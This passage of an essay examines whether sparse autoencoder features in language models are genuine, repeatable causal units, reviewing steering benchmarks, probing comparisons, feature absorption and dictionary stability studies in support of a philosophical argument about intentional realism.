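| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | slightly below 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe detects concepts far better than the labelled SAE feature does, but it steers worse. The fourth row uses the dictionary feature that best detected each concept in the example texts, instead of the one chosen by label. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but again did not improve steering. The higher detection score shows that the dictionary usually contained a good detector, and that the label often pointed to a different feature.

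Two stronger methods also use examples of the concept. LoRA finetunes a model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both detecting and steering the concept. On the larger Gemma model, LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401. The ReFT-r1 result is more troublesome for features because ReFT-r1, like feature steering, adds one direction to the activations.

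The SAE's score also depended on how the feature was used to steer. Adding the feature's direction gave the score of 0.165, while clamping the feature gave only 0.088.

### What a steering score measures

The benchmark combines the ratings for concept (*c*), instruction-following (*i*) and fluency (*f*) by their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is zero, so is the score. These steered answers from Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same kind of judge, show how this works in practice:

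| Feature | Request | Answer | *c* | *i* | *f* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alcohol | "Good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Formula 1 | A verse of a Rick Astley song | Lyrics about pole position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ornithology | The history of Walt Disney | A life of Disney as a bird | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

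For the alcohol answer, the calculation is 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. The China feature clearly had an effect, since a request about Alabama produced a guide to Beijing, but the answer scored zero because it ignored the request. An ordinary average of the three ratings would have given it 1. The benchmark therefore measures useful control, which is what an engineer wants, rather than causal efficacy alone. A realist about beliefs needs only efficacy that fits the content.

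The last row shows a different problem. The judge gave the answer zero for the concept, although it describes Disney growing up among finches and sparrows, which is at least close to ornithology. In another case, a feature labelled "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the growth of muscle through exercise, and the judge again found no trace of the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also had a small group of students rate some answers. The students tended to score higher than the judge on some ratings, but there was no clear sign that the judge favored one method over another.

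Since each rating is 0, 1 or 2, an answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83 percent of the SAE's answers scored zero. We can't tell from the average how many of these answers lacked the concept and how many contained so much of it that they no longer addressed the request. Only the first kind would count against the feature's efficacy, or at least against its label.

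### Why a good detector can be a poor way to steer

A small example shows why reading a concept and changing it can require different directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The second records how formal the text is. The first records the same formality, plus 1 if the text is positive:

$$\mathbf{x} = (p + n,\; n)$$

where *p* is 1 for positive texts and 0 for others, and *n* is the formality. If formality varies a lot, the first number alone is a poor guide to whether the text is positive. Subtracting the second number removes the formality and leaves exactly *p*, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). But if positive and negative texts are equally formal on average, the difference-in-means is (1, 0).

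Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises *p* by 1 and leaves the formality unchanged. Adding the probe's weights gives (*p* + *n* + 1, *n* − 1), which is the activation of a text with positivity *p* + 2 and formality *n* − 1. This raises positivity too much and also makes the text less formal. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes the general mistake. A probe is a rule for turning an activation into a number, and steering with it treats that rule as an activation.

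Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on three recent open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They constructed a series of directions running from a probe to the difference-in-means:

$$\mathbf{w}_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

Here Δ**μ** is the difference-in-means, and Σ describes how the activations vary among texts of the same class. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for this variation, as the weights (1, −1) did. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction approaches the difference-in-means. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

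For truthfulness and for positive sentiment, the best detector was never the best direction for steering at the main layer the researchers studied. Across ten layers, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference-in-means direction did. But for sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference-in-means direction, although a direction between the two did better still. Much of that advantage disappeared when the researchers found and tested the directions on the same kind of text.

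The probe's poor steering in AxBench is therefore not very surprising. An SAE partly avoids the problem because it uses one list of numbers to detect a feature, in its encoder, and another to steer with it, in its decoder. This may be why the SAE steered better than the probe even though it was worse at detection.

The example also shows that the split between detecting and steering is compatible with realism. A single variable, *p*, both records something about the text and can influence what the model writes, but the best direction for reading it differs from the best direction for intervening on it cleanly. A realist expects a belief to respond to the world and to guide action, but has no reason to expect the same direction to be best for both measuring and changing it.

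Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of why directions fail to steer. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it. For a small push along a direction **v**, the change in this probability is approximately a product of three factors:

$$\sigma_p(J\mathbf{v})\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(\mathbf{r})\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(\mathbf{r}, J\mathbf{v})$$

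*J***v** is the change the push makes to the scores of all possible next tokens, and **r** is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

- **Capacity**, the first factor, is how much the push changes the output at all. Later layers ignore most directions. Depending on the model, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions out of thousands.
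- **Responsiveness**, the second, is how easily the concept can gain probability in this context. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of *q*, it equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 0.5 when *q* is one half and 0.01 when *q* is one in ten thousand. With the other factors equal, the same push has fifty times less effect in the second case.
- **Alignment**, the third, is whether the push favors the concept's tokens over others. If it is negative, the push suppresses the concept.

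The researchers found that difference-in-means directions had about 26 percent more capacity than probes. They then trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. Across four models, these "causal probes" steered 17 to 118 percent better than ordinary probes, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Ordinary probes evidently pick up information that helps identify a concept but that later layers hardly use.

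Responsiveness may also explain part of prompting's advantage. When Shafran and Geva steered gently enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5 percent of the added probability went to the 2.5 percent of tokens that were already most likely. In AxBench, the concepts have to appear in answers where they don't belong, so their tokens usually start with little probability. A prompt makes those tokens likelier from the start by changing the context, whereas steering with a direction has to raise their probability in a context that doesn't support them.

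A concept can also be present at a layer where steering has no effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a flexible classifier could detect factual concepts at a middle layer of a small Gemma model, but steering there with a difference-in-means vector did nothing. Failure to steer at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the concept is never a cause.

### Selecting features by their effects

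Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench underrates SAEs because it steers with many features whose job is to detect things. They propose an output score that finds the others cheaply. A feature's direction favors certain tokens, which an experimenter can list by applying the model's final step directly to that direction. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature, and check whether those tokens really become more likely. For the highest-ranked of them, they compute

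$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where *r* is the token's rank among the |*V*| tokens in the vocabulary and *p* is its probability. The output score is the value of *P* with the feature amplified minus its value without. The test does not use the feature's label or any examples of the concept. A very low threshold, 0.01, excluded about 60 percent of a random sample of features.

They then repeated AxBench on the larger Gemma model:

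| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain, but part of it appeared before they selected any features. Their repetition of the original experiment scored higher than the original, which they attribute to a different sample of instructions or to instability in the judge. Compared with their own result without selection, selecting features with the strict threshold raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31.

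The comparison with other methods is also not quite fair, because the selected features cover only some of the 500 concepts, while the other rows are averages over all of them. If the concepts kept after selection are easier to work into an answer, difference-in-means and LoRA would score higher on them too. Still, selection clearly separates features that steer from features that don't, while AxBench's average includes both.

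Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a judge could predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it, and they used AxBench's measure of steering.

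The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs would also steer better about 65 percent of the time. The association was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with only about 50 active features per token, and it disappeared among those with several hundred. The division between detecting and producing features would lead us to expect a weak link, since this kind of interpretability concerns only what activates a feature.

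Wang and colleagues also proposed a way of selecting features. They amplified each one and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, in either direction. They kept the features with the largest changes. Average steering scores rose on all three models:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
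| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The averages imply a gain of 13 to 41 percent over the output score, less than the 53 percent that the paper claims. The criterion ignores content and measures only whether a feature makes a large difference to the output, yet the features selected this way are better at producing the concepts in their labels. Many of the low scores in AxBench must therefore come from features that do little when amplified, not from features with strong but inappropriate effects.

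The researchers also report that the correlation with interpretability vanishes after selection, and conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. Their result doesn't establish this, because they correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement over its own starting score, not with its score after selection. An interpretable SAE that steered fairly well to begin with might improve by a smaller percentage and still have a higher final score.

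### Relabelling features

Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the labels. They used posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects from cooking to physics. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity on a post predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. They then clamped each feature, at a strength chosen separately for each pair, while a Gemma model answered 20 instructions.

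Several forums yielded features that steered about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing the strength separately as an improvement on AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept, so the gain more likely comes from the labels and the selection of features. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their existing labels and got scores close to those in AxBench.

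Leaving out the output score made little difference. Features could be selected mostly by when they were active, and they still tended to produce their topics when clamped. This supports realism more than the same result would if features were picked for their effects, because the search did not build in the match between a feature's causes and its effects. The result is somewhat at odds with Arad and colleagues' finding that few features both respond to a topic and produce it. One possible explanation is that the 50 best pairs come from the small group that do both.

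The two results can both be right because the studies answer different questions. AxBench starts from a sample of existing labels and estimates how well a typical labelled feature steers, while Jørgensen and Hansen pick the best feature-label pairs they can find and show how well some features steer. The best cases are enough for a realist who wants to show that a model has some discrete, meaningful causes. The typical case matters more for the claim that a model's concepts in general correspond to dictionary features, and results for typical features remain poor.

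There are other reasons for caution. The method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well. The tags were simpler than the usual labels, and they also improved prompting. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on the same 500 concepts with the smaller Gemma model. That experiment used different instructions and shorter answers, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that a well-tuned LoRA can do considerably better than the version the features matched.

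### Does steering worse than a prompt mean that a feature is not a cause?

The minimal interventionist standard does not require a feature to be a stronger cause than a prompt. Suppose Alice went to the office because she wanted to see her research assistant. Offering her a thousand dollars would have been a more reliable way to get her there than strengthening that desire, but the desire still caused her to go.

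A prompt can affect what the model writes only by changing its activations. A prompt about baseball will presumably activate features for baseball, along with features for following instructions and many others. If so, prompting may work partly through the same feature that steers badly when an experimenter amplifies it alone. An experimenter could check this by removing the feature while keeping the prompt. AxBench doesn't include this test, since it compares complete methods rather than how each one works. Gemma's developers also trained it to follow prompts but not to handle a direction added to its activations.

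Jørgensen and Hansen found that their relabelled features came close to prompting on the ratings for concept alone, so the remaining gap in overall scores must come mostly from answers that ignored the instruction or lost fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model. That damage is a good reason not to use features in a product, but a feature that brings in its topic nearly as often as an explicit request does plainly has a causal effect.

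Low scores are evidence about whether a feature's effect fits its content. A sensible answer that included the concept would have scored above zero, but for the typical labelled feature, most answers scored zero even at the best strength the experimenters found. This counts against the usual labels, and perhaps against the idea that a feature can be changed alone, but not against the claim that features have causal effects.

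### Does a better direction mean that the model uses something else?

Comparing a feature with another direction is more damaging, because nearly everything else is the same. Both interventions add a vector to the same activations at the same layer, and the same judge rates the results. If the SAE had found the variable that the model uses for a concept, changing that variable should change the model's behavior especially cleanly. When difference-in-means or ReFT-r1 does better, it is natural to suspect that the SAE found only a fragment of the real variable, or a mixture of several variables.

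The inference is still invalid, as the earlier example of positive and formal texts shows. Suppose later layers compute the first number minus the second, and so respond to exactly *p*. Suppose also that the SAE has a feature whose encoder computes *p* and whose direction is (1, 0). This feature is exactly the variable the model uses. A push of length 1 along its direction raises *p* by 1, but a push of the same length along (0.71, −0.71) raises *p* by 1.41. The second direction gets some of its extra effect by lowering the formality. Whether it scores higher on a benchmark depends on how heavily the judge penalizes that side effect, not on which variable the model uses.

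A concept may also be spread over several features, as San Francisco was in Claude's largest dictionary. Suppose a model has four such features, with directions at right angles, and the sum of their strengths in later layers determines how much the model writes about the city. A push of length 1 along one feature raises the sum by 1, while a push of the same length divided equally among the four raises each by ½ and the sum by 2. The combined direction steers twice as well, but the model still uses each of the four features as a variable. A difference-in-means computed from texts about San Francisco would be close to the combined direction.

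Some evidence supports this reply. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with only the features most strongly associated with a behavior was not the best choice. Other features whose directions resembled a probe's steered about as well, which suggests that steering should include the related features into which a concept has split. But the reply creates a problem for the realist, because if the real cause is a group of features, no single feature is the discrete state corresponding to the concept. Egan's version of the requirement, on which a small cluster of beliefs may change together, allows such groups, but a realist should be able to say which features belong to a group before seeing which combination steers best.

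An inaccurate label may also explain a feature's poor score. AxBench computed the difference-in-means from texts written to fit the label. If the label misdescribes the feature, the two directions represent different concepts, and the feature can score lower even if it is a good variable for something else. The results of selecting features partly support this reply. At layer 20 of the larger model, the difference-in-means scored 0.322 and the unselected features 0.293, but features with high output scores reached 0.546. ReFT-r1 remains the main challenge, though the selected features slightly outscored it at layer 31.

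ReFT-r1 has its own advantage because its training rewards directions that change the output in the desired way. Such training can find a direction that produces the behavior through a mechanism the model seldom or never uses by itself, much as a drug can raise someone's heart rate through a pathway that exercise does not use. A direction that steers extremely well may therefore be a worse guide to the model's own variables than one that steers moderately well and that researchers found without looking at its effects.

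Shafran and Geva's results suggest a harder problem, which is that a concept may have no single best direction. They calculated the direction that would most promote a concept's tokens in each of several contexts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost at right angles. In later layers they were more alike, but a direction taken from one context still had at most about 40 percent of the alignment of the best direction for another.

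This weakens the inference from "another direction steers better", since a direction that steers better on average may be no closer to what the model uses in a particular context. But it also makes identifying any fixed direction with a belief or a concept harder. A realist can again reply that one state may have different effects in different contexts. For example, the thought of San Francisco might make "fog" more likely in one sentence and "bridge" more likely in another. The measurements concern immediate effects on words, so they cannot distinguish one state with many uses from many separate states.

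Finally, intentional realism does not depend on SAEs. If a difference-in-means vector steers the model toward a concept better than an SAE feature does, the SAE may have missed a state that the model has, as the general-purpose SAEs did in GPT-2 Small. But the vector is weaker evidence about the model's own categories, because the experimenter chooses the concept and can compute a vector for any way of sorting texts, however arbitrary. An SAE is trained without a list of concepts, so a feature that matches one is informative about the categories the model uses.

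A more direct test would steer with the better direction while holding the feature at its ordinary strength. If the effect disappeared, the better direction would have been working through the feature, and the feature could still be the model's variable. If the effect did not change, the model would have another way of producing the behavior, and the sceptic's inference would be much stronger. Benchmarks that only rank methods cannot distinguish these outcomes.

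## Whether features track concepts and recur when retrained

A realist needs features to be meaningful, repeatable units as well as causes of behavior. Probing studies and comparisons of retrained dictionaries test the first requirement. A feature labelled "harmful requests" should be active on harmful requests and little else, and if it is a real part of the model, a second dictionary trained on the same model should contain it too. These studies do not directly test whether a feature causes behavior, although a few use interventions to compare dictionaries.

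### Probes built from features

In AxBench, simple probes detected concepts better than labelled features did. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much wider comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a text was written by an AI. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on the strengths of the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

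With so many tasks and SAEs, feature probes are bound to do best on some tasks by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on new test data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without feature probes among the options. With plenty of clean, balanced data, the practitioner chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding feature probes slightly lowered average performance.

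The researchers had expected features to help more in difficult conditions, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

| Condition | What they varied | Result for feature probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average benefit |
| Imbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent of examples in one class | no average benefit |
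| Noisy labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average benefit |
| Shifted data | test texts translated, altered or made harder, on 8 tasks | often worse than an ordinary probe |

A feature for "mentions of living rooms" illustrates the last result. It distinguished English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from those without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate at all on the French phrase. It seems to track an English phrase, although its label names a kind of room. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, responded to the bridge in several languages.

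An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for features when the classifier used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and the feature probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the ordinary probes used only the last token. When they added a baseline that could learn which tokens to attend to, the win rate fell to 8.7 percent. They describe this as a recurring pattern in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, saying that promising gains disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

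A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences often did not match the labels in a standard grammar dataset, and many of the sentences it flagged really were ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and if their majority verdict is correct, about 25 percent of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. An SAE is trained without the labels, so this is what we would expect if the model has its own state for grammaticality and the SAE found it. However, the ordinary probe could also reveal labelling errors, so finding them did not require an SAE.

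### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task of practical importance, detecting whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. Their training data included harmful requests, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also included harmless requests, some of which quoted harmful-sounding text but asked only for something innocuous, such as its word count. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocuous requests.

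An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on this final test. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar texts, but did distinctly worse on new kinds of text. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the final test than one trained on the original activations, so the dictionary had discarded some relevant information.

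The team gave SAE research lower priority because of this result and other groups' negative findings on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They did not call SAEs useless. A feature for question marks had helped them notice that only their harmless examples contained questions, a difference that an ordinary probe could have exploited unnoticed. They corrected this before the comparison, and the fix probably helped the ordinary probe.

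The result has several possible explanations, with different implications for realism. The SAE may have missed a concept that the model has. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe may combine many other concepts to predict it. A commenter on the post suggested a third possibility, that the model has a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always agrees with the human concept but differs in unusual cases. A feature for "schmarmful" intent would do poorly on the test but would be a better guide to the model's behavior than a feature for the human concept.

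Marks, who worked on the earlier feature-circuit experiments, objected that this kind of probing does not test how well an SAE decomposes activations, since even a perfect dictionary might not yield classifiers that generalize better than ordinary probes, which have more information to work with. This is a good reason not to judge features in general by the result, but it does not explain why no small set of features was enough to detect a concept that a single direction captures almost perfectly. If a model does have a discrete state for harmful intent, these dictionaries did not isolate it.

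### Feature absorption

A feature can also fail to activate on cases that its label plainly covers. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites the standard example, from Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". The specific feature activates on "lion" but the general one may not, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one's function.

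The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first recording that a word starts with L and the second that the word is "lion". Then "lamp" produces (1, 0) and "lion" produces (1, 1). Two dictionaries can both reconstruct these perfectly:

| Dictionary | Direction for "starts with L" | Direction for "lion" | Total strength on "lamp" | Total strength on "lion" |
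|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 |

The absorbed dictionary has the lower penalty, so training favors it. Its encoder for the general feature subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion". The feature is then active on words that start with L except "lion", and a short label will probably omit that exception.

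Absorption can therefore mislead an experimenter who tests whether a feature is a cause. Removing the general feature on "lion" changes nothing, even if the model is using the fact that the word starts with L, because the feature is already at zero. Amplifying it would still work, because its direction is still (1, 0). The same feature could pass a steering test and fail an ablation test, even though the model treats first letters the same way in both.

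More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million activations. Those trained on less data frequently had less absorption than the one trained on all 500 million. Changing the training objective looks more promising. Smith and colleagues point to Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested dictionaries of different sizes are trained together and which seem to reduce absorption substantially.

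### Retraining the dictionary

SAE training starts from random weights. If a model has one correct set of features and training finds it, different random starts should lead to the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether features recur using two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired every feature in one SAE with a partner in the other so as to make the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is still close in a space with hundreds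 of dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly always almost perpendicular.

Only 42 percent of the features were shared between dictionaries, and only 30 percent for larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B. In a comparison of nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the older design, which penalizes the total strength of the features, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token.

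Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single dictionary therefore seems to omit meaningful features that another run would find. A clear label is evidence that a feature follows a pattern in the text, but only weak evidence that the feature is one of the model's own units.

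Some later figures are much lower. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of features had a unique close match in a dictionary trained from a different start. Too little training may partly explain such low figures. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 with one trained on 500 million activations and found that 2 percent of features matched closely after 5 million activations and 29 percent after 50 million. The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full one, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that features would recur.

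Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, as the data grow, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data converges on the same features as one trained on all the data. The proof requires that training finds the best possible dictionary and that there is only one, ignoring the order of its features. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for a language model.

The most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It estimated how often each feature reappears across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different starting points. About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent, and the rest fell in between.

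Stable features also have a larger effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage. The labels of unstable features mostly concerned surface details such as punctuation and word fragments, whereas stable features more often had labels for phrases, grammatical constructions and broader topics. A realist would hope for this pattern, since the features most likely to be units of the model also have larger effects.

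The unstable features seldom recurred individually, but as a group they occupied nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how this can happen. They built activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided into directions in many ways and the division differed between runs.

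### Splitting and merging

Gerasimov and colleagues credit Leask and colleagues (2025) with showing that features also vary with dictionary size and that researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. Leask and colleagues concluded that features are not canonical units, meaning the one correct set of parts that make up an activation. Paulo and Belrose note that a larger dictionary may replace one feature with several more specific ones. For example, "San Francisco" became eleven features in Claude's largest dictionary. They also note that a second SAE trained on the first one's features can break them down into more specific parts.

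Splitting is less damaging to the realist than instability across random starts, because people's concepts also come at different levels of detail. Someone can have a concept of dogs and concepts of several breeds. But the experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary, and that size determines whether they find one state for San Francisco or eleven. A claim that a certain number of discrete states caused an action therefore needs support from something other than the dictionary.

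### Random networks and random dictionaries

A harder test is to train SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) did this, and automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of the features. A random network's activations depend on the input text, so a feature can follow a word or a punctuation mark even though the network has learned nothing about it.

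Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a random version of GPT-2. Many features again had labels that predicted their activity well, but very few recurred across runs. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, but label quality did not. This is some of the best evidence that the stable features reflect something the model learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept a trained language model and made part of the SAE random. In one version, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In a second, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random. These are results for Gemma 2:

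| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The last row is a causal test. For example, the experimenters try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. They train a mask that selects which feature strengths to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then score whether the intended fact changes and whether other facts stay the same. An SAE with random directions did fairly well. Since the mask can select many features at once, success shows that some combination of features can produce the edit. This is a much weaker result than showing that one feature corresponds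 to one fact.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it looks. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma 2's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given target. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn much about where its features should point. The versions with fully random parts are cleaner controls, and they fell well short of the trained SAE on reconstruction and editing. They came close only at detecting concepts with a single feature, perhaps because a dictionary of more than 70,000 features will contain some that match a given concept by chance.

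Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. The SAEs mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones. So even when activations are built from discrete features, a dictionary can explain most of their variance and still miss most of those features.

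### Retraining the model

Ramsey and colleagues argued in 1990, based on their two small networks, that systems storing the same belief may have nothing in common that a science could generalize over. To test this claim, researchers have to compare models that were trained separately. Retraining a dictionary does not test it, because the language model stays the same. If two dictionaries for one model disagree, the difference comes from the method. Perfect agreement would show only that the method is reliable for that model.

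*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four models trained in the same way from different random starts, though it does not use dictionary features. Maps of the models' large-scale structure looked very similar, with the same patterns of tokens clustering toward the same ends. This is evidence that training produces repeatable structure, but the maps are too coarse to show that the models share a state for any particular belief.

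Studies that pair individual features across separately trained models typically find counterparts for only a minority of them. The spaces that features span are easier to match, and according to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues (2024) found them to be similar even in different language models.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four models at once. The models, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, had about a billion parameters each and divided text into tokens differently. Each model had its own encoder and its own set of directions, but they shared the same dictionary entries, so entry 500, for example, had to work for all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Most of its features were active about equally often in all four models, even when features were selected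 separately for each model.

Among features with a clear label in at least one model, the label was also fairly accurate for the others, although only 17 percent of the tested features had such a label when the models shared a single label per feature. In a more selective sample, one label fitted all four models for 88 of 90 features. Amplifying the same feature moved each model's text toward the same concept.

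The features' roles matched less closely. Ognev and colleagues used Arad and colleagues' scores to measure how well a feature detects a word and how well it produces one. Between pairs of models, the correlation was 0.52 for detection and 0.48 for production. Two models can therefore have features that respond to the same texts but use those features somewhat differently.

Part of the similarity comes from the training method, which made the four models use the same features and rewarded the SAE for reconstructing one model's activations from another's feature strengths. To reduce this influence, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only a new encoder and new directions for each. Hunyuan-1.8B, which had played no part in building the dictionary, fitted it as well as it fitted a dictionary of its own. But this test is not fully independent, because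 the new encoder also learned to match the original models' choice of features.

These results weaken the 1990 claim but don't refute it. Ramsey and colleagues looked for common properties among units and weights, and the four models share even less at that level than the two small networks did, since they differ in design as well as training. Yet a single label can often describe a feature in all four models and be used to predict roughly what amplifying it will do. A science could generalize over such features, with exceptions, as medicine generalizes over hearts that differ in size and shape. However, the evidence mostly concerns concepts and topics, and nobody in these studies looked for a shared state with the content that dogs have fur.

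### The strong feature hypothesis

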